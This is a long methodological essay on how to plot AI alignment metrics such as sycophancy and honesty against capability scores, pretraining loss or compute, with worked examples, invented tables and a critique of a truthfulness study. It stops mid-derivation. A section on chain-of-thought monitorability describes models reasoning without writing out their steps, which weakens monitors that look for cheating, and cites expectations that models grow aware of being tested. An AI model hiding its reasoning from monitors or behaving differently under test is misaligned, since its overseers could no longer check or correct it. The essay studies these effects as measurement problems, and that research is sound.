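Suppose each unit of capability raises sycophancy by 2 points (β = 2), each unit of safety training lowers it by 3 (γ = −3), and each extra unit of capability comes with one extra unit of safety training (δ = 1). The fitted slope of sycophancy on capability is then β + γδ = −1, so more capable models appear less sycophantic even though capability itself increases sycophancy. Residualising on capability removes both the confound and the real effect of capability, leaving the effect of safety training that is unusually high or low for a model's capability.

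If the researcher could measure T, including T in the regression would recover β, but developers rarely publish how much safety training they do. Comparing models within a family removes some differences in method from the trend, but larger models may still get different post-training than smaller ones.

Residualising can also hide the benefit of an intervention that works by making a model more capable. Suppose a developer adds reasoning training that raises capability by 5 points and honesty by 10 percentage points, and that across all models honesty rises by 2 percentage points for each point of capability. The residual doesn't change, because the capability gain predicts the whole improvement. The 10-point improvement still matters to someone deciding whether to use the model, even though the training improved honesty no more than an ordinary capability gain of that size would.

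Errors in the capability score cause the opposite problem. If they flatten the fitted slope to 80% of its true value, a fifth of the capability trend stays in the residuals. In a survey where honesty rises with capability, the most capable models would tend to look more honest than expected, and their developers would get credit for the difference.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep using metrics adjusted for capability. They note that early work on how well vision models handle distorted images controlled for general accuracy, but later work returned to metrics more closely tied to capability. They recommend metrics that exclude capability by definition, such as the calibration term of the Brier score. MASK similarly compares a model's statement with the model's own belief instead of with the truth. Neither metric subtracts a fitted trend, so a real effect of capability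 on calibration or honesty can still appear in the plot.

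## Loss, compute and capability records published by AI companies

Outsiders can rarely plot closed models against loss, because usually only the developer can measure it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining losses for their own models, and Anthropic compared some of them with capability scores. From 2023 to 2025, the loss of OpenAI's base models barely fell while its finished models became far more capable, so plots against loss and against capability show very different progress.

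### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The series covers 13 models and uses a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase as the test text. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits. A Weights & Biases post on GPT-4.5 reports that OpenAI had earlier judged that model's pretraining mainly by its loss on internal code, because public benchmark questions, or close variants of them, often appear in training data.

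The losses in this series are low. GPT-4o's is about 0.904, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Du and colleagues found their threshold of 2.2 on other text, so it does not correspond to any point on this chart.

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception, with a loss of about 0.876. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, and an internal model had a lower loss still.

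Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to loss against release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR with Tom Cunningham. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. These rates are equivalent to falls in perplexity of 2% and 14% a year.

The fit excludes the internal model, but it estimates four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) from about a dozen points, so the exact ratio is less certain than the existence of a speed-up.

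The bend may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then benefited all at once from the research and spare compute it had accumulated. GPT-4.5's position fits this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had a similar loss, so the first part of the 2026 fall in loss only returned OpenAI to its GPT-4.5 level. The rest of the fall, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2, was new progress.

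The models are very unevenly spaced on this axis. Most of those released over three years are clustered at one end, and those released in 2026 are spread over the rest.

### The same years on the Epoch Capabilities Index

On the ECI, the acceleration came almost two years earlier, in April 2024, when the best score started rising nearly twice as fast. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models appeared and leading developers turned to reinforcement learning at roughly the same time. Before that, GPT-4 had held the highest score for about a year. The second-longest lead, according to Epoch AI, was o1's, at a little over three months.

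The disagreement is clearest in the 22 months between the two bends. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 ECI points a year for the best models, which would be about 30 points over that period. METR's fitted loss falls by only 0.04.

This comparison is between an industry-wide trend and a single company's losses. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist splits the ECI trend by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend accelerated only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. OpenAI's models held most of the top places on the index for a while after the 2024 acceleration, so the industry trend is a reasonable proxy for OpenAI's own over at least part of those 22 months.

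nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a misbehaviour caused by that training would appear at two different dates in a plot against release date, one for each company. A plot against loss would show no bend at either date, only models with similar losses and different rates of misbehaviour.

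### Equal loss, different capability

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with a loss curve for Anthropic's models. Loss falls over time in both companies' curves, but each company tests its models on its own code, so the loss values aren't comparable between companies.

Kaplan's reply also shows that models with almost the same pretraining loss can have very different capability scores, which is its most important result for choosing an axis. GPT-4o and o3 have losses of about 0.904 and 0.902 but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. The same effect is smaller among Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its update known as 3.6, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

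The losses of OpenAI's models come from Pachocki's post, and the capability scores come from Kaplan's reply. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written summary in Japanese, lists both side by side and marks OpenAI's losses as approximate.

The capability scores are from AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, not Epoch AI's. The two are easy to confuse because both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks. AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version gives more weight to programming and agentic tasks, and Epoch AI's to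 advanced mathematics.

The choice of index probably doesn't create the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Ivanov used Epoch AI's version and also found that capability rose at a fixed loss, by 6.9 points a year. From GPT-4o to o3, it rose 22 points in 11 months, more than three times that rate. This is probably because all of Ivanov's models were reasoning models, whereas the step from GPT-4o to o3 includes the introduction of reasoning training.

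### Plotting an alignment metric for these models

Suppose someone measured two misbehaviours in four of OpenAI's models. The table shows the models' published losses and capability scores, with invented misbehaviour rates. The rate of behaviour A rises by one percentage point for each AECI point, and the rate of behaviour B rises by half a percentage point each time the loss falls by 0.001.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
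|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 20% | 24% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 25.5% | 10% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 32% | 11% |

Behaviour A follows a gradual, perfectly straight trend when plotted against AECI. When it is plotted against loss, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 form a nearly vertical line from 10% to 32%, and GPT-4.5 is well to one side of it, at 20%. A line through GPT-4o and o3 would rise by 22 percentage points for a 0.002 fall in loss. Extending that line to GPT-4.5 would give a rate above 300%. The sign of its slope is also doubtful, because a small error in either loss could reverse the order of the two models.

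Behaviour B, conversely, forms a straight line against loss, but against AECI its rate jumps from 10% to 24% and then drops back to 10%. A researcher who used only the capability axis might dismiss GPT-4.5 as an outlier, although its pretraining was much better than that of the other three models.

GPT-4.5 is therefore the most informative model to test. If its rate is between those of GPT-4o and o1, the behaviour probably follows overall capability. If its rate is clearly above those of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, pretraining is the better explanation. A result from one model wouldn't be conclusive, since OpenAI may have post-trained GPT-4.5 differently in other ways.

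Surveys of open models rarely offer this kind of contrast. In the survey by Ren and colleagues, compute and capability correlated at 0.97 among base models. Across the four OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and AECI is only 0.08. Kaplan chose these four models to show a disagreement, so the correlation across all of OpenAI's models may be stronger.

The shape of a trend across the 2026 bend also depends on the axis. Suppose the rate of some misbehaviour rises by one percentage point per ECI point, and ECI rises by 16.6 points a year throughout. At METR's two rates, each fall of 0.01 in loss would go with a rise of 7.5 percentage points before February 2026 and 1.1 afterwards. The ECI plot would show a straight line, while the loss plot would show misbehaviour rising steeply and then nearly levelling off, which could look as if a safety measure had started to work.

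### A measure that follows pretraining

At least one safety-related measure, *monitorability*, seems to vary with pretraining. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers can have a second model read those steps for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Monitorability is how well this check works, and it gets worse when a model can do the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

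Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Loss is a better horizontal axis for this ability than a capability index, which also rises when reinforcement learning teaches a model to use written steps better.

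The finding implies that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 should be about equally good at unwritten reasoning despite their different AECI scores, and that GPT-4.5 should be better than all three. Unwritten reasoning should therefore follow the same pattern as behaviour B.

Pachocki uses the result in a similar way. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which he links to the study and says he expects the main methods of checking models for misalignment to degrade further as loss falls. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained.

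Loss is not necessarily the right axis for alignment metrics in general. Unwritten reasoning is an ability, and pretraining builds most of a model's basic abilities, but post-training may matter much more for whether a model uses that ability to hide something. Even monitorability depends partly on what the model writes, so two models with equal loss could be equally able to reason silently but differ in how often they do.

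### Compute and algorithmic progress

OpenAI's chart has release dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka wanted to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would show whether the fall in 2026 came from larger training runs or better methods.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same compute, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available at the time. Outsiders' estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but companies also need it for experiments, and the compute axis of an alignment plot counts only the final training run.

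Overestimating compute by the same factor for every model doesn't change the slope of a trend, because all the points shift sideways by the same distance on a logarithmic axis. But the slope changes if the factor grows over time. Suppose sycophancy rises by 10 percentage points between two models that used 3 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The slope is 21 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If outsiders estimate the first model's compute correctly but put the second's at 3 × 10²⁶, they will calculate a slope of 10 points.

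Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how companies probably calculate algorithmic progress, using made-up numbers:

1. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵.
2. It uses the scaling curve of the 2025 methods to work out how much compute they would have needed to match the 2026 model. Say the answer is 10²⁶.
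3. It divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ and reports a gain of about 3 times.

In this example, compute tripled, but the 2026 model performs as if it had used ten times as much compute with the old methods. On a logarithmic axis, plotting actual compute shows slightly less than half of that tenfold gain. Moving the 2026 model to 10²⁶ would show all of it, much as Ruan and colleagues did when they converted other model families' capability into Llama 2 compute.

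The correction for algorithmic progress depends on the scale of the comparison, because some methods help more in larger runs. Davidson supposes that the 2026 methods, given only 10²⁵ FLOP, match the old ones given 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is 2.5 times instead of 3.3. The correction also depends on how the company measures performance. A change that improves only reinforcement learning would count as progress on a benchmark but not on pretraining loss. Anyone who adjusts compute for algorithmic progress in an alignment plot therefore needs to report both the size of the runs and the measure of performance behind the adjustment.

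### Different tokenizers

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison of loss per token would make Anthropic's models look better at prediction.

Suppose an OpenAI model has a loss of 0.90 per token, and another company's model predicts the same text equally well but splits it into 30% more tokens. The second model's loss per token is 0.90 ÷ 1.3 = 0.69. This falls within the range of about 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities", even though the second model is no better at prediction.

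Slopes depend on the tokenizer just as levels do, although according to oaoage's summary, Kaplan's two curves allow a comparison of slopes but not of levels. If the tokenizer divides every loss by 1.3, it also divides the yearly fall by 1.3, so a slope of 0.156 would become 0.12. The date of a bend and the ratio of the slopes before and after it would not change, so they are safer to compare between companies.

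In reply to the tokenizer objection, three OpenAI employees said that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that an adjustment would be easy. They are right about the number of tokens, since measuring loss in bits per byte removes its effect, but everyone has to use the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think that an independent organisation could build a shared test set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). However, Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that some differences between tokenizers remain even in bits per byte.

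Using a shared test set also assumes that all the models are trained to predict the next token. Larsen and colleagues point out that if a company trained for a different objective, such as filling in missing words, its loss would no longer measure quite the same thing. They also describe an extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could still be very capable.

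### A change of tokenizer within OpenAI's series

The tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for this change. If it doesn't, GPT-4o probably looks worse than it should compared with GPT-4, because its total loss is averaged over fewer tokens.

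If the new tokenizer needed only 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's test code, GPT-4o's loss per old token would be 0.904 × 0.97 = 0.877. That reduction of 0.027 is more than a year of progress at METR's earlier rate, so some of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could come from the change of tokenizer.

The tokenizer change can't explain why GPT-4o and o3 have similar losses, because both models came after it. It also wouldn't explain the bend in February 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again around then.

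### A small test set made of code

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

The small size mostly makes it harder to tell apart models with similar losses. If the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error on the average difference over 40,000 independent tokens is about 0.005. That would be too large to tell GPT-4o from o3, but much smaller than the fall of more than 0.1 over nine months that METR's later rate implies. The true margin is wider because neighbouring tokens in a program aren't independent.

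Testing only on code is a more serious weakness. Ord's second objection, which Ivanov discusses, is that recent models have had more training on code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the ordinary things companies tune to improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in early 2026, the curve could bend without a matching improvement on prose.

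Ivanov's results address part of this objection. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all more recent than the models' training data. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and his estimate of how fast capability rises at a fixed loss hardly depended on which mixture he used. But the models came from other developers, and a strong correlation across models of very different sizes doesn't rule out a shift in one company's series. Losses on the individual datasets within each mixture also agreed less closely than losses on the mixtures, which is a reason to distrust a test set drawn from a single codebase.

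An older paper, *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), avoided the problem by measuring perplexity separately on 585 domains, from a newspaper's website to a Reddit forum about depression, rather than assuming that results on one would carry over to the rest. For an alignment plot, loss on text close to the behaviour being studied would be especially useful. A model's loss on code may be a reasonable guide to how it cheats on programming tasks, but there is less reason to expect that loss to predict how the model responds to a distressed user.

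### Missing the effect of post-training

According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledges difficulties including progress outside pretraining. In response, he proposes combining perplexity with other measurements. According to oaoage's summary, Anthropic plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

In an alignment plot, the omission can be useful as long as the other axis is also available. With loss L and capability score S for the same models, a researcher can fit

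M = k + βL + γS

where M is the alignment metric. The coefficient γ shows how the metric changes with capability among models with equal loss, where the differences come mostly from post-training and reasoning effort. The coefficient β shows how it changes with loss among models with equal capability. The two can be estimated separately only if L and S don't move together, which makes OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 unusually valuable. After February 2026, loss began to fall quickly as well, so newer models may no longer separate the two effects as clearly.

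## Testing whether within-model and cross-model data fit one curve

If checkpoints and finished models, or models from different companies, don't follow a single curve, pooling them can give a slope of the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine face the same problem with repeated measurements of people, and most of their tests also work for models.

### Simpson's paradox

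In *Simpson's paradox*, a trend in combined data reverses within every group. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues warn in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (2013) that this is most likely when researchers carry a conclusion from one level to another, such as from differences between people to changes within one person. For example, people who answer test questions quickly tend to be more accurate, but a person who speeds up makes more mistakes. Similarly, a trend across different finished models may reverse across checkpoints of one run, which are like one person at different times.

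The trend can mislead without reversing completely. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) point out in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* that accounting for another variable can also weaken or strengthen a trend.

The following data are invented. Each of three model families has one training run, with checkpoints after an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of its training.

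| Family | Training compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Capability score | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 50, 55, 60, 65 | 30%, 28%, 26%, 24% |
| B | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 40, 45, 50, 55 | 34%, 32%, 30%, 28% |
| C | 16, 32, 64, 128 | 30, 35, 40, 45 | 38%, 36%, 34%, 32% |

Within every family, sycophancy falls by 2 percentage points each time compute doubles. But a straight line fitted to all twelve data points against log compute rises by 0.7 percentage points per doubling, because the families that used more compute are also more sycophantic, and this difference between families outweighs the fall within them.

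Plotting the same points against capability score removes the paradox. All twelve then lie on one line:

sycophancy = 50 − 0.4 × score

The curves merge because the families differ only in how much capability they get from the same compute. B needs 16 times as much compute as A to reach the same score, and C needs 16 times as much as B.

The lines would not merge if the developer of A had also trained its model against sycophancy. If that training lowered all four of A's rates by 8 points, A's line on the score axis would be parallel to the others and 8 points below them. Moving A 20 score points to the right would put it back on the common line, but no benchmark result would justify the move. Sliding parallel lines sideways can always make them coincide, so each family's position on the axis has to come from data other than the alignment metric.

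### A model with offsets and slopes

The possibilities fit into one equation. For checkpoint or model i in family f,

M_fi = g(x_fi) + u_f + v_f · (x_fi − x̄) + e_fi

where M is the alignment metric, x the position on the capability axis and x̄ its average. The common curve is g. The offset u_f moves a whole family up or down, v_f makes its slope steeper or flatter than the common one, and e_fi is the remaining error. Pooling is justified if the offsets and the slope differences are too small to matter.

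A *mixed-effects model* estimates the common curve together with the spread of the offsets and slopes, which are usually assumed to be normally distributed. The estimated offset for a family with only two noisy points stays close to the average, while the estimate for a family with plenty of data can be further from it.

Two studies have applied this idea to capability benchmarks. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) gave each model family its own offset but used the same slopes on model size and training tokens for all families. On some benchmarks, a version with one shared offset predicted about as well. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) treated the offsets as random and used data from 285 models in 170 families. They consider a single global curve inadequate for data this varied.

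Even with family offsets, no single combination of size and tokens suits every skill. In the fit by Cai and colleagues, mathematical skill depended more on training tokens and commonsense reasoning more on model size. For a budget of about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, the fitted optimum is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for commonsense reasoning. Both optima are at the edge of the search range, so the exact numbers mean little. But since the two skills depend so differently on size and tokens, at least one of them will not follow a single curve when plotted against compute.

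Training data can change the slope as well as the offset. *Baby Scale* (2026) compared small models trained on recordings of what children hear with models trained on synthetic dialogues. For each of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it regressed the score on the dataset, the logarithm of training tokens and their interaction. The interaction was significant in 12 of the 16, so the two datasets had different slopes in those cases.

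### Separating the slope within families from the slope between them

The pooled slope is a weighted average of two others. The *within-family slope*, β_W, describes how the metric changes as one family moves along the axis. The *between-family slope*, β_B, describes how the average metric differs between families with different average positions. In the invented data, β_W is −2 points per doubling of compute and β_B is +2. Differences within families make up 32% of the variation in log compute, so the pooled slope is

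0.32 × (−2) + 0.68 × 2 = 0.7

This number mixes changes during training with differences between the families. It would also change if someone added checkpoints from one family, even if the models stayed the same.

To estimate the two slopes separately, a researcher splits each position into the family's average x̄_f and the distance from that average:

M_fi = k + β_W (x_fi − x̄_f) + β_B x̄_f + u_f + e_fi

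An equivalent form, due to the economist Yair Mundlak, keeps the raw position and adds the family average:

M_fi = k + β_W x_fi + θ x̄_f + u_f + e_fi

Here θ = β_B − β_W, so testing whether the two slopes are equal means testing whether θ is zero. In the invented data, θ is 4 on the compute axis and zero on the score axis. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* confirms that the two forms are mathematically equivalent and give the same within-group slope.

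Bell and Jones (2014) explain in *Explaining Fixed Effects* that a random-effects model without the family average is biased when the offsets are related to the horizontal variable, and that adding this average, Mundlak's extra term, solves the problem. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019) recommend the within-between form as the starting point for data of this kind in *Fixed and random effects models*.

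The test has little power when there are few families, because the between-family slope is estimated from one average per family. With three families, the test has one degree of freedom, so θ must be about 12.7 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2.3 times with ten families. A non-significant result from three families is therefore almost no evidence that the data fit one curve. It is more useful to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and check whether the whole confidence interval for θ lies below it.

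Pooling requires a small spread in the family offsets as well as a θ of zero. If some families are 10 points above the curve and others 10 points below, for reasons unrelated to capability, the two slopes can be equal even though no single curve describes the models.

The slopes of individual families also need comparing. A simple test takes the difference between each family's slope and the average slope, divides it by the standard error of that family's slope, and sums the squares of the results. Suppose three families have slopes of −0.40, −0.35 and −0.60 points of sycophancy per score point, each with a standard error of 0.05. The sum is 14, well above the 5% critical value of 6.0, so the slopes differ. *Testing Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels* (Pesaran and Yamagata, 2005) develops a version for data with many groups. Alignment studies rarely have many families, so simulating the test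 on data of the same size is safer than relying on its large-sample theory.

### Checkpoints of one run are not independent

If the standard errors in that example were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the sum would be 3.5 and the slopes would be compatible. Treating checkpoints as independent observations can easily understate standard errors by a factor of two or more.

Suppose that, because of their shared training, the errors of any two checkpoints in a run have a correlation of 0.8. For estimating the run's offset, 40 checkpoints are then worth

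40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.8) = 1.2

independent models. The slope along the run is less affected, since an error that all the checkpoints share cancels out. Errors that drift slowly during training don't cancel, and they can look like a trend.

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected losses from 485 pretrained models and estimated that loss varies by up to 4% between random starting points, or 0.08 at a loss of 2.0. Saving more checkpoints from one run won't reveal whether its starting point made its loss unusually high.

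Checkpoints are still worth using. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of large models much better when they fitted all the checkpoints of smaller models, not just the final checkpoints. They recommend dropping checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens, where loss is erratic. For OPT and Pythia, this reduced prediction errors from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. When the budget allows more training, they suggest adding models of different sizes, which varies both the random starting point and the size.

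The remedy in the analysis is to treat the run as the unit, either by fitting a slope to each run and analysing the slopes, or by resampling whole runs when computing confidence intervals. Stata's *Fixed effects or random effects* notes that Mundlak's test, unlike the older Hausman test, can be used when errors within a group are correlated. For the Pythia data of Michaelov and Bergen, treating the run as the unit would mean analysing the eight runs' slopes against model size, which leaves 6 degrees of freedom, compared with 60 in their regression. Even the eight runs aren't fully independent, because they were all trained on the same documents in the same order.

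### Noise on the horizontal axis

Random error in a capability score flattens the within-family slope more than the between-family slope. This is because the checkpoints of one run cover a narrower range of capability than a whole survey does, and because averaging over checkpoints removes some of the noise from each family's mean.

In the invented data, the within-family and between-family slopes are both −0.4 on the score axis. If each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the fitted slopes would be about −0.25 within families and −0.38 between them. With enough families, a test would reject the single curve even though the behaviour follows it exactly.

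Errors shared by a whole family have the opposite effect. If the benchmarks suit one developer's style of training, all of that developer's checkpoints shift together along the capability axis. A shared error of the same size would leave the within-family slope at −0.4 and flatten the between-family slope to about −0.32.

Whoever ran the training knows the token count and compute exactly, so within a run these measures have no measurement noise. Benchmark scores do, but the noise can be estimated. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models, varying their initial weights and data order. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more over the last few checkpoints of a run also tended to vary more between runs, with R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. A few late checkpoints can therefore indicate which benchmarks are too noisy to use as an axis, without training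 more models.

Splitting the benchmark questions into two random halves also allows a correction. Let S₁ and S₂ be a model's scores on the two halves. The slope is then

β = covariance(M, S₂) ÷ covariance(S₁, S₂)

Chance errors on different questions are independent, so they inflate the variance of a single score but not the denominator. Splitting the questions does not correct errors that affect both halves, such as those caused by a developer giving its model extra practice at multiple-choice questions.

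### Predicting a family left out of the fit

If one curve describes all the models, it should predict a model family that was left out of the fit. *Leave-one-family-out prediction* tests this by fitting the curve to all families but one, predicting the missing family's metric from its models' positions on the capability axis, and repeating this for every family.

The invented data fit one curve poorly on the compute axis. The average error is 5.5 percentage points, compared with 4.7 from ignoring compute and guessing the average of the other two families. The slope also changes sign, from +0.7 with all three families to −0.2 without family C. On the score axis, the error is zero.

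The test has to leave the whole model family out of the fit. Removing single checkpoints at random leaves their neighbours in the fit, which makes the prediction easy. Closely related models cause the same problem. When Maia Polo and colleagues tested predictions for a family of base models, they also removed the chat versions of that family from the fit, and they removed the base versions when testing a chat family.

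However, they included the smallest model of the family being tested in the fit. One model is enough to set a family's offset, so good predictions show that families share a slope, not that they share a curve. Cai and colleagues also included smaller models from the same families as their test models, and nearly all of their 95% prediction intervals contained the true scores. This approach may be enough for a researcher who can test one small model of each new family.

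Borrowing part of a curve sometimes works for loss too. Choshen and colleagues took the effect of model size from other researchers' models and estimated the rest of the curve from a single model size in the target family. Using checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion version to within 1%. But their error was 37% when they predicted the loss of the 175-billion OPT model from the 8.7-billion one, so the method may fail when the difference in size is twentyfold rather than sevenfold.

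### Deciding whether to pool

These checks work best in a fixed order:

1. Choose the axis before looking at the alignment metric, and write down the largest difference between families that can be ignored, such as 3 percentage points.
2. Plot every run in its own colour and check that the families overlap on the axis. If they don't, a bend in the common curve is indistinguishable from a difference between families.
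3. Estimate θ with standard errors that treat each run as one unit. Multiply both ends of its confidence interval by the range of the family averages. If θ could be as large as 0.1 per score point and the averages span 20 points, the possible discrepancy is 2 percentage points.
4. Compare the families' offsets and slopes with the limit from step 1, correcting for noise in the score where possible.
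5. Leave out each family in turn. The prediction error should be well below that of guessing the average, and close to the measurement error of the alignment metric.

If all the checks succeed, checkpoints and finished models can share one curve. If the slopes agree but the offsets don't, the plot should have parallel curves. Checkpoints then help estimate the slope, but not the height of another family's curve. If the slopes differ too, each family needs its own curve, and an average slope would describe a typical family without predicting any particular one.

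With two or three families, these checks will often be inconclusive. It is then safer to fit separate curves, because an unnecessary offset only reduces precision somewhat, while wrongly merging the curves can reverse the trend.

### A reported phase change in truthfulness

*Lying Is Just a Phase*, by Adil Amin, shows why the order matters. Across eight Pythia models, scores on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, the paper's measure of reasoning, correlate at −0.989. Among Llama, Falcon and OPT models above 7 billion parameters, the correlation is above +0.78. Amin interprets the change of sign as a phase transition at a critical model size.

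But the first correlation is within one family and the second is across several. A developer with better data could produce models that score higher on both tests, which would create a positive correlation between families regardless of the correlation within each one. The two correlations would then differ in sign without any phase change.

The first correlation may also reflect model size. If one score rises steadily with size and another falls steadily, they correlate at nearly −1 even if neither affects the other. Amin's permutation test (p = 0.00004) rules out a chance match between the two scores, but not a common dependence on size.

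Several of the paper's other analyses bear on whether family differences explain the result:

- *Removing family averages.* Among models in the positive phase, this raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.82. It is the right way to remove offsets, but Amin had assigned models to that phase because both scores rose together between neighbouring sizes. A positive correlation within families was therefore almost guaranteed.
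- *Dividing by width.* Dividing both scores by the width of the model's internal representation changed Pythia's correlation from −0.989 to +0.963. Amin acknowledges that a shared, growing denominator can create a positive correlation. Pythia's width grows tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, so two percentages that change by less than that will both fall after the division.
- *Predicting Llama 2.* Equations fitted to Pythia predicted the benchmark scores of three Llama 2 models with an average error of 5.6%, compared with 10.2% for a simple polynomial. This is a real test on a new family, though a small one. The paper is also inconsistent about the fit, since one figure caption adds the first LLaMA family to the fitting data.
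- *Leaving out one company at a time.* For recent models, the average error was 9.2%. But this analysis related software engineering to science questions and had no measure of truthfulness.

Amin also replies to the suggestion of Simpson's paradox. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the similarity between internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness prompts fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer. Amin argues that differences between models can't explain a change inside one model. That is correct, but the similarity of two representations is a different quantity from the correlation of two test scores, so the drop doesn't show why the score correlation is negative in Pythia and positive among large models.

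Changes of direction within a single family are better evidence, because comparing sizes within a family cancels that family's offset. The paper reports such changes at sizes from 0.12 billion parameters in OPT to 7 billion in Falcon. These estimates are uncertain. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and small differences between neighbouring sizes can have the wrong sign by chance. For Pythia, the estimated critical size is 3.5 billion, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and its upper end exceeds the size of the largest Pythia model. The correlation of −0.989 over all eight sizes also suggests little or no reversal within Pythia.

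OPT is even harder to interpret because its critical size is about that of its smallest model. Nearly the whole family should therefore show a positive relation, but the paper reports a correlation of −0.428. Families with no reversal, such as Phi and Qwen3, count as having a critical size below their smallest model, which makes the theory hard to refute with existing model sizes.

The negative relation in older, smaller models seems solid, with correlations between −0.98 and −0.99 in each of Pythia, BLOOM, Cerebras and GPT-Neo. It is unclear whether the relation reverses at a critical size or whether newer families are better trained. A fairer test would fit all 63 models in the study at once, without first sorting them by the sign of the result. It would give each family its own offset, let the slope change with size, and require the reversal to appear in families left out of the fit.

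### Why an interaction doesn't rule out one loss curve

In Pythia, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell faster during training in larger models. A single bent curve against loss or compute would produce the same interaction between model size and training, so this result doesn't show that large and small models follow different curves.

Suppose accuracy depends only on loss, M = f(L), and that loss follows the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. The interaction between log N and log D is then

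∂²M / (∂ln N · ∂ln D) = f″(L) × (aA/N^a) × (bB/D^b)

The last two factors are always positive, so the interaction has the same sign as f″ and is zero only where f is straight. If accuracy falls slowly at high loss and faster at low loss, f″ and the interaction are both negative.

An invented rule shows the size of the effect. Let accuracy be 50 − 40 × (2.6 − L)² percent, and take the losses from the refitted constants:

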